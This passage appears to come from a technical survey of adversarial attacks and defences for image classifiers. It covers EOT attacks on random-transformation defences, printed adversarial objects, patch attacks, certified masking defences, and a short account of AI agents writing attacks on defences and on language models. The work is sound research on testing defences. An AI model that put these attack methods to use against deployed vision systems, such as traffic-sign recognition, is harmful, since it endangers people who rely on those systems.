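Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work, which is one reason many defences have looked strong when first published. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a description of a defence, usually the paper, along with the defence's code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. A computer can score the result by checking whether the images fool the defence.

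The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 that experts rewrote as clear exercises for a course. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. The best agent on research code broke 21%. The gap between the exercises and the research code suggests that much of the difficulty came from disorganised, poorly documented code.

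Later models did better in the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

The scores are limited evidence of which defences work. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which could have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't noticeably improve its results. Some implementations may also be simpler than the original defence or use poor settings, so breaking one doesn't prove that the method itself fails. An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence that the defence works, because another attack may succeed.

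AI agents have also begun to improve on attack methods. *AI Agent Research*, a blog post about a project from March 2026, describes how Claude Code developed attacks on language models that outperformed 33 existing methods. Similar progress in attacking image classifiers would make adaptive tests easier for developers to run and reduce the value of filters that only make an attack more work.

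## Random transformations at test time

An attacker who knows a fixed filter and its classifier can compute a perturbation that works against both together. If the system instead rotates, crops or resizes each image by a random amount chosen when the image arrives, the attacker can't fit the perturbation to that exact transformation. But a perturbation that works for most of the possible transformations is enough, and an attacker can usually find one by averaging gradients over many of them. Randomness gives better protection against attackers who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs.

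### Why a small rotation can undo an attack

The idea of randomly transforming images at test time came from the observation that adversarial images often lose their effect after minor transformations, such as a change of viewing angle. Rotating an adversarial image slightly can therefore restore its correct label. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites two earlier studies that found this, including *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*.

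The toy classifier from the first section shows how a random shift can weaken an attack. A crafted perturbation of 8/255 moves the classifier's total by 96 because the sign of every change matches the sign of the weight at the same position. Suppose those signs vary at random from pixel to pixel. If the system shifts the image by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead, and about half of the changes move the total against the attack. The perturbation then has no more effect than random noise, which typically moves the total by about 1.7.

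*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) describes a defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues that randomly resized and padded each image. The defence came second in a 2017 competition, but its designers had not tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the transformations.

### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) includes the randomness in the attack. Athalye and colleagues choose a distribution T of transformations t and look for an altered image x′ that solves

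maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) ],

while the average distance between t(x′) and t(x) stays below ε. Each round of the attack has three steps.

- The attacker draws several transformations at random and applies each one to the current image.
- For each transformed copy, the attacker computes the gradient back through the classifier and the transformation to the original pixels.
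- The attacker averages the gradients, moves the image one step in that direction and brings it back within the limits.

Suppose the system in the toy example shifts every image to one of nine positions in a 3 × 3 block. For each pixel, the attacker averages the nine weights that could multiply its value and changes the value in the direction of that average's sign. This moves the total by about 26 at each of the nine positions, which is much less than 96 but more than enough to reverse the sign of a total of 10.

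Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each. The transformations combined rotation of up to 22.5° either way, rescaling, shifting, changes in brightness and added noise. Over 1,000 new random draws of these transformations per image, the classifier assigned the adversarial images to the target class 96.4% of the time and to the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly in 70.0% of draws.

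They also made physical objects, for which x′ is the colour pattern on the surface and t renders the object from a random angle and distance under random lighting. The attack also allowed for camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors. Of 100 photographs of a printed turtle, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle" and 2 "turtle". The attack succeeded less often with a printed baseball, which was labelled "espresso" 59 times and correctly 10 times.

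An attacker generally needs a larger perturbation when the defence draws from a wider range of transformations. Replacing every pixel with a random value would remove any perturbation, but it would also remove the object the classifier has to recognise. A random defence therefore needs transformations that disrupt the attacker's changes far more than they disrupt the object.

### Barrage of Random Transforms

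Edward Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. It applies randomly selected operations in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) counts ten groups of operations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT on ImageNet against FGSM, PGD and an attack that combined EOT with BPDA. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

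The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents BaRT as a reply to EOT and argues that the number of possible combinations makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare. Choosing five of ten operations in order gives 30,240 sequences, before counting the random strengths. But EOT only has to estimate an average gradient, and the precision of that estimate depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker samples, not on the number of sequences.

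For example, suppose the gradient at one pixel averages 1 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the right sign about 58% of the time, the average of 25 draws 84% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time. These figures are the same whether there are a thousand possible sequences or a billion, so a large pool of operations helps the defender only if it makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw.

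### Why the first attack on BaRT was too weak

Some of BaRT's operations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each operation and used that network's gradients instead. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, because its designers could not release their code or trained networks, and compared this attack with others. They used Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, with a budget of 16/255. Every attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT. The table shows accuracy in percent.

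| Gradient used by the attacker | Nearly all BaRT operations | Differentiable operations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained stand-ins | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Every operation treated as if it changed nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients, with stand-ins only where none exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

Using exact gradients where they existed halved the measured accuracy. The stand-ins were so inaccurate that ignoring the operations altogether gave a stronger attack.

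One problem was that each output pixel of the stand-in networks depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. They had also been trained on untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that earlier operations had already altered. Because BaRT applies several operations in a row, one bad gradient can spoil the whole result.

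*A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) randomly shifts, rotates and rescales each image. The paper reports about 80% accuracy after 50 rounds of BPDA, which, as described there, computes the gradient as if the image had not moved. A rotation of 10° moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels, so much of the gradient ends up in the wrong place. An attacker can avoid this error by using the exact gradients of the shifts, rotations and rescaling. The evaluation also covered only targeted attacks, which succeed only if they produce one particular wrong answer.

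### A stronger attack on a tuned defence

BaRT's weakness might have come from poorly chosen settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues also tried to build the best defence of this kind. They started with 33 operations, kept to differentiable ones so that attackers could use exact gradients, and let an automatic search tune how often and how strongly the system applied each one. The system classifies n transformed copies of each image and averages the class probabilities:

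g(x) = (1/n) · Σ softmax(f(t(x; θᵢ))),

where θᵢ stands for the operations, order and strengths drawn for copy i.

The researchers then improved the attack in three ways.

- Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses. The new attack averages the logits first and then uses the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. This made the gradients vary less from draw to draw.
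- It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which carry information past a group of layers. These gradients agree better across draws.
- It adds momentum, so each step also uses gradients from earlier steps and the draws behind them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1 | 85.5 |
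| PGD with ordinary EOT | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| New attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

On Imagenette, an evaluation with ordinary EOT would have given 71% robust accuracy for a defence whose true robust accuracy was at most 6%. All three changes to the attack mattered. Using momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy only to 23%, and using the other two changes without momentum reduced it only to 51%.

AutoAttack did worst because it usually stops as soon as the system misclassifies the image. When the system is random, that error may be due to chance, and the same image may be classified correctly on the next run. A good score against AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence works.

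On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved little on ordinary EOT, and the defence kept 29.9% accuracy. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure, 29% under a tailored white-box attack, as a reason to count BaRT among the few defences that have held up. The claim is fair in that most defences of this type fall to near zero, but adversarial training without random operations kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests.

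Training the random defence on attacked images did not help much. Its accuracy rose to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.7% on Imagenette. The attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength against this defence, and running that many for every training batch would be far too slow. Training used 50 steps instead, so the network trained on weak attacks.

These figures are averages over ten new draws for each attacked image. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has an easier task. If the image fools the system in 20% of draws, the chance of at least one error in ten submissions is 89%.

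### Learning to tolerate the randomness

Random transformations also make clean images harder to classify, so developers usually train the network on transformed images. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2022 that this training removes the protection the transformations provide. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* that a network is more vulnerable to white-box attacks if it tolerates the randomness but loses accuracy on clean images if it doesn't.

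The argument is exact for a network with perfect tolerance. If f(t(z)) = f(z) for every image z and every transformation t, then

average over t of f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ).

The random step makes no difference to the answer, and the attacker can ignore it.

In the toy classifier, random shifts reduced the attacker's effect from 96 to 26 because neighbouring weights had unrelated signs. A classifier that tolerates small shifts has weights that change slowly across the image, so neighbouring weights usually share a sign. The perturbation then keeps most of its original effect of 96 after the shift.

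Azulay and Weiss found that real networks' predictions are only partly stable under transformations, and mainly for images like those in their training data. Random transformations can therefore still give some protection after training. Without this stability, accuracy on clean images can fall, as it did when a standard network used the voting defence against rotations described earlier.

Randomized smoothing avoids the dilemma, because its guarantee doesn't depend on confusing the attacker.

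### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined random transformations with a new way of counting votes inside the network. The small, constant movements of the human eye partly inspired this defence.

The system makes four versions of a CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and resizes them all to 32 pixels. It adds noise before and after resizing, shifts each version by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four versions as a single image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

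The second part uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog. They therefore attached a simple classifier to each of several layers and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax.

- It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so every layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
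- It subtracts each class's highest score over all layers from that class's scores.
- It takes the third-highest remaining score for each class and returns the class for which this is largest.

Suppose four layers score "dog" at 3 and "cat" at 0, and an attacker has pushed a fifth layer to 0 for "dog" and 20 for "cat". Averaging gives "cat" 4 and "dog" 2.4, so the one corrupted layer decides the answer. With CrossMax, the third-highest normalised score is 0 for "dog" and −3 for "cat", so "dog" wins.

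Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that a ResNet-152 without adversarial training reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, above the best published results. When they altered images without a tight limit on the size of the change, so that the network would assign them to a chosen class, the changes often looked like that class to people. They took this as a sign that the network had learned human-like features.

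### The reply and its corrected version

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence was masking its gradients. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random draws. They also altered the network's last layer to guarantee that every test image had an adversarial image nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the reported accuracy.

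CrossMax added to the masking because it takes the score for a class from just one layer, and that layer can change abruptly as the image changes. The researchers therefore computed perturbations against a copy of the network that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, then tested them on the real defence. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 images from each dataset. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above.

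| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is 62%, not 72%, because the researchers trained the defence with its public code. The higher published figures came from larger models that were trained for longer and were not public. The reply therefore doesn't directly test the strongest versions, including those with adversarial training. Still, the attack used only known techniques against the parts that all versions share, so a larger network alone is unlikely to close such a gap.

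The first version of the reply contained a serious error. Each stage of its multi-stage attack measured the 8/255 budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total permitted change grew with every stage. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported that changes reached 160/255, twenty times the budget, and that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stayed within the limit.

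Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, credited Fort with finding it and added results from a separate team. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. The defence retains some robustness, at 11% and 14%, but on CIFAR-10 this is far below the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. To prevent such mistakes, the corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the defence.

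The two sides also disagree about whether people can interpret the perturbations. Fort found that they often could when the attack stayed within the budget. Zhang and colleagues found interpretable perturbations in only some images, and noted that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had interpretable gradients but little robustness. Interpretable perturbations are therefore not good evidence that a defence works.

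### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who has no gradients. Square Attack, for example, keeps a random change to a square of the image only if the score for the correct class falls relative to the others. If the system transforms each query at random, the attacker is really comparing

f(t₁(x + u)) with f(t₂(x)),

where u is the new change and t₁ and t₂ are different draws. The difference between the draws can hide the effect of u.

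If a useful square lowers the score by 0.01 and random rotation makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single comparison gives the right answer 53% of the time. Averaging 50 queries on each side of the comparison raises this to 69%, and reaching 98% takes about 800 per side. A white-box attacker also has to average over draws, but each gradient gives information about every pixel, while each of the query attacker's comparisons gives information about only one square.

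Ali and colleagues tested this with random rotations of up to 10° either way and random crops that kept at least 80% of the image before resizing. They added these transformations to adversarially trained networks and returned the most common prediction over several draws. They compared this with an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to each query. The attacker had a perturbation budget of 12.75/255 and up to 100,000 queries per image, and averaged ten queries for each comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50.

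| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.7 | 32.2 | 61.6 | 9.8 |
| With Gaussian noise | 87.8 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 18.1 |
| With random crop and resize | 88.1 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 27.5 |
| With random rotation | 88.7 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 25.6 |

Random rotation added 22 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without reducing clean accuracy. On ImageNet, both transformations clearly outperformed noise, which also lowered clean accuracy more.

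The randomness itself produced the gain. Rotating every image by the same 10° reduced a smaller CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 36.1% to 26.6%. Combining several draws was also important. Random cropping gave 26.4% accuracy under attack with one draw per answer and 48.4% with a vote over 50 draws.

In the main test, an attack succeeded as soon as one vote went wrong, which can happen by luck. In another test, the attacker used the full budget to find a more reliable error, and the researchers tested the final image with a vote over 100 new draws. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 62.7% with random rotation and 54.3% with Gaussian noise.

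Ali and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who averages more than 500 queries per comparison might do better. At 10,000 comparisons, that would take over five million queries for one image, which a commercial service could notice or make too expensive. They did not test transfer attacks, which need few or no queries. The defence also adds computation to each classification, since the system has to run the network on every copy.

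Face recognition provides some evidence about transfer when the preprocessing is unknown but not random. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that find and crop a face before identifying it, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. When the attacker assumed the wrong face detector, the attack's success rate fell by up to 78%. Averaging the attack over several detectors and resizing methods, much as EOT does, improved transfer by up to 27%, so the attacker could recover part of the loss without knowing which detector the system used.

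### DRIFT and disagreeing gradients

If EOT works because gradients from different draws partly agree, a defender could try to make them disagree. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) trains four small filters to do this and puts one, chosen at random for each input, in front of an existing, unchanged classifier. Every filter is differentiable, so the attacker can compute exact gradients.

They measure the agreement between two filters by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, g₁ and g₂:

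Γ = (g₁ · g₂)² / (‖g₁‖² ‖g₂‖²).

The agreement between filters is 1 when their gradients point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers this agreement while keeping clean images correctly classified. It also uses adversarial images made by attacking the classifier without a filter.

Guesmi and Shafique report 53.8% accuracy for a ResNet and 56.7% for a vision transformer on ImageNet under PGD with EOT, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Clean accuracy was 84.7% and 80.5%, respectively. BaRT's accuracy in their tests was between 5% and 11%, although they seem to have applied it to networks that had not been trained on its operations. They also checked for gradient masking and found that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded and matched small measured changes in the loss.

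These results came from attacks that averaged only five draws per step. The paper's appendix reports results for the vision transformer against attacks that used more draws.

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points as the number of draws rose from five to 20, and it was still falling at 20. The headline figures therefore overstate the defence's robustness.

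With only four filters, an attacker can get the exact average gradient from four gradient computations instead of sampling filters at random. Five random draws would miss at least one filter 77% of the time. The momentum and improved loss that worked against the tuned version of BaRT could strengthen the attack further.

The theory behind DRIFT also does not rule out this attack. It bounds how well a perturbation computed against one filter transfers to the others, but EOT targets all the filters together. Suppose the four filters' gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other. To a first approximation, a step along their sum raises the loss through each filter by half as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length aimed at that filter alone. The attacker would then need a perturbation only twice as large as for a single filter.

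The comparison with adversarial training is also uncertain. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests, an adversarially trained ResNet kept 16.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, while Sun and colleagues measured 30.2% at the same budget for a fast form of adversarial training. The test set may also have been small, since many of the published percentages are multiples of 1/189, which would fit a sample of 189 images and a margin of error of about seven points. A useful retest would use a larger sample, average over all four filters and run the attack until accuracy stopped falling.

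## Masking windows against adversarial patches

Fixed filters fail against informed attackers because some of the attacker's changes survive the filter. Covering the altered pixels with a black square removes all of the changes, but the defender has to know where to put the square. If the attacker can alter only one small region, the defender can try squares all over the image and compare the classifier's predictions. For many images, the defender can also prove that no change to such a region can produce a wrong answer.

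### Patch attacks and small receptive fields

An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker on a road sign, lets an attacker set the pixels in one small region to any values. The attacker can place the region anywhere, even on top of the object, but can't change the rest of the image. The usual test allows a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, which is 32 × 32 in a 224 × 224 image. Randomized smoothing, the other defence with a proof, covers much smaller changes. Altering all 3,072 values in this square by half the brightness range gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 28, while the smoothing results described earlier stopped at a radius of 2.

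In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, causing it to misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs. They give two reasons. First, ResNet-50 computes features at a grid of positions, and each feature depends on a part of the input, called its receptive field, that is 483 pixels wide. One small patch therefore lies within the receptive fields of most features. Second, ResNet-50 averages the features before choosing a class, and the patch creates extremely large values at some positions, which dominate the average.

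PatchGuard therefore uses a network with small receptive fields. If the patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, this is 6, so the patch can alter at most 36 features. A 224-pixel image has 26 × 26 = 676 features at this spacing, and the other 640 stay exactly as they were.

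PatchGuard also changes how the network combines its features. It finds a cluster of features with unusually strong evidence for one class and removes it before adding up the rest. A patch has to add strong false evidence to change the total much, but such evidence is detected and removed. Because the patch can alter only a limited number of features, PatchGuard proves for some images that no patch succeeds.

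The drawback is that a network limited to small windows can't make full use of an object's overall shape. On ImageNet, PatchGuard had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Ordinary networks at the time exceeded 80% on clean images.

### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks the image instead of the features, so it works with any classifier. It applies a set of square masks in two rounds, with the masks arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

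- It applies each mask separately and classifies the masked copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label and stops.
- If they disagree, it examines each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place, adds every mask in the set as a second mask and classifies the results. If all these copies receive the same label as the copy with one mask, it returns that label.
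- If no mask passes this check, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog "cat". Most copies with one mask still show the patch and receive the label "cat". One copy, in which the mask hides the patch, receives "dog", and another, in which part of the patch is visible, receives "fox". Adding masks to the "dog" copy doesn't change its label, because the patch is already hidden. One of the masks added to the "fox" copy hides the patch, and the label changes to "dog". The system therefore rejects "fox" and returns "dog", although "cat" was the most common label.

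A simpler system could just raise an alarm when the labels disagree in the first round. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, does this, but an attacker can then stop the system from giving any answer.

### Why the proof works

PatchCleanser certifies a clean image x with correct label y if the classifier f is right for every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all masks m₁ and m₂ in the set.

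The symbol ⊙ means blacking out the pixels under a mask, and m₁ and m₂ may be the same mask. Once a mask covers the patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same masks, so the classifier labels it correctly whatever the patch contained. The condition rules out all three ways the system could return a wrong label.

- All the copies with one mask could agree on a wrong label. This can't happen, because at least one mask covers the patch and that copy receives the correct label.
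- A wrong label could pass the check in the second round. This can't happen either, because one of the added masks covers the patch and that copy receives the correct label.
- The system could fall back on a wrong majority. In that case, the mask that covers the patch must have given the correct label as a minority answer. Every copy with a second mask added to it is also correct, so the system would already have returned the correct label.

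The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker computes the patch, so better gradients or a better loss function can't invalidate it. Double masking requires a tester to check only a few hundred known pictures, whereas an attacker could produce far too many to check against the rounding filter described earlier.

### Placing and counting the masks

Consider one row of an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide and six masks. The patch can start at 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 positions. Dividing these among six masks gives the stride, or distance between neighbouring masks:

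s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33.

Each mask has to cover a patch that starts at any of 33 consecutive positions, so its width is

m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64.

The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it fits inside the image. A mask that starts at pixel i covers every patch that starts between i and i + 32, so the six masks cover starting positions 0–32, 33–65, 66–98, 99–131, 132–164 and 160–192. These ranges include every position at which the patch fits, the last of which is 192.

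In two dimensions, six positions in each direction give 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. There are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of identical masks, so certification takes up to 666 classifier calls. Classifying an image takes 36 calls if the labels agree and at most 666 if they don't.

Using fewer masks saves time, but each one has to be larger. With two positions in each direction, each of the four masks is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. In the PatchCleanser tests, going from 36 masks to four cut the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds. Clean accuracy fell by about one point, but certified accuracy fell from 62% to 44%.

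Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that settles disagreements by comparing two masks at a time and discarding one of them. It needs at most 71 calls and has the same certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

### Results on ImageNet

With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 0.9 points below the undefended network's 84.8%. It certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

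Accuracy under an actual attack is higher than certified accuracy, but it depends on the attack. In a test on 1,000 images, the defended system was 77.2% accurate under a weak patch attack and 69.9% accurate under a stronger one, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. Both attacks targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack might lower the defended system's accuracy further, but not below the certified 63.6% on these images.

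Certification fails most often when the object is small, because one or two masks can hide it completely. Results also vary by class. The system certified every test image of African hunting dogs but only 4% of the images of Appenzellers, a dog breed.

### Training on masked images

As in the grid test for rotations, a single error is enough for an image to fail certification. A classifier that usually classifies images with black squares correctly may still misclassify one of the 666 pictures. PatchCleanser therefore normally trains its classifier with Cutout, using two squares of 128 × 128 pixels per image. The table shows certified accuracy in percent with and without this training. The patch covers 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other datasets.

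| Dataset | ResNet, without | ResNet, with | Vision transformer, without | Vision transformer, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 89.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.9 | 65.3 | 18.4 | 71.7 |

In this case, augmentation during training supports a proof by making more images meet the theorem's condition, without changing the theorem or the masks. Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons. The gain was smallest for the transformer on ImageNet, probably because transformers already tolerate missing parts of an image fairly well.

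Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained on the most harmful masks instead of random ones, much as worst-of-10 training does with rotations. For each training image, they tried all 36 masks, kept the one with the highest loss and then tried the other 35 on top of it. This takes 71 classifier calls instead of 666, and a version that starts with larger masks takes 26.

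With the faster version, the transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.2% to 63.1% for a 2% patch and from 58.1% to 62.3% for a 3% patch. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. Random pairs from the defence's own mask set did no better than ordinary Cutout, so the gain came from choosing harmful masks.

Traffic signs are a harder case because a small symbol in the centre often determines the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used double masking with a ResNet-50 trained only on unmasked signs and certified 4.8% of 2,000 German traffic signs. With a smaller network, they certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

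They then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. The ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The baseline left out Cutout, which the published PatchCleanser used, so the comparison overstates the improvement over the published method. On SVHN, where small central digits also determine the class, Cutout alone raised certified accuracy from almost zero to over 65%.

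### Attacks outside the guarantee

PatchCleanser's certificate doesn't cover changes spread over the whole image. Two masks hide at most about 16% of the image, so most of a PGD perturbation remains in every masked copy. If the classifier gives all the copies the same wrong label, PatchCleanser returns that label in the first round. Fog and sensor noise also remain in the unmasked parts.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed patch size. In the example above, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. The mask over pixels 0–63 misses its last pixel, and the mask over pixels 33–96 misses its first. A developer can allow for larger patches, but only with larger masks. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy was above 80% even with the larger patch.

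Masks designed for a square patch can fail to cover a long, thin one. Xiang and colleagues found a set of six mask shapes that can cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image's pixels, from a stripe one pixel high to a 22 × 22 square. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a square alone.

Defending against two patches requires two masks in each round, so certification has to check every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, that would be 66,711 masked copies of each image. In the PatchCleanser tests, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches each covering 1% of the image and 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%.

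### Faster versions

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduced computation by combining small receptive fields with double masking. The first part of the network runs once per image, and its small receptive fields ensure that a patch can alter only a limited block of features. The system then applies double masking to these features, so only the remaining layers run repeatedly. Dividing the network at a later layer makes the system faster but less accurate.

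The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet for a 2% patch, and speed on one graphics card. PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its original paper because its network had less training data.

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, fast setting | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
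| PatchCURE, divided halfway | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |

The fast version of PatchCURE is almost as fast as the undefended network, but its certified accuracy is 17 percentage points below PatchCleanser's. The most robust PatchCleanser setting is about 90 times slower than the undefended network. That speed may be acceptable for checking single photographs, but it is too slow for a car's camera.

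### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, using only one round of masking. It lists Saha and colleagues' 64.9% as the best earlier certified result with a vision transformer. CertMask's certified figure is not the same kind of guarantee, because its theorems prove that at least k masks cover every possible patch (k = 6 in the main tests), but not that the voting rule then returns the correct label.

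If the labels disagree, the rule returns a label that exactly six copies received, or the most common label if no label has exactly six. Suppose six masks hide the patch and those copies are labelled "dog". If one other copy is also labelled "dog" and the patch changes the rest to "cat", "dog" has seven votes and the system returns "cat", which the theorems don't rule out.

CertMask's claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the test, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while double masking needs at most 666 classifier calls.

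PatchCleanser's certificates also apply only to clean test images with known labels, so an operator can't use them to decide whether to trust the prediction for a new picture that may already contain a patch. Replacing the correct label in the condition with the network's own prediction removes the need for a known label. However, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this can't certify a patched version of a certified image if the patch has changed the network's prediction. The condition requires the label to stay the same under every mask, and the mask that hides the patch changes the label back.

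MRCert uses up to four masks to distinguish clean images from patched ones. On ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches that had fooled the network, it returned the correct label with a certificate in 35.1% of cases, while PatchCURE did so in none. The trade-off is lower certified accuracy on clean images, at 57.8% versus PatchCURE's 63.5% for 16-pixel patches, and 39.5% versus 53.4% for 32-pixel patches. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

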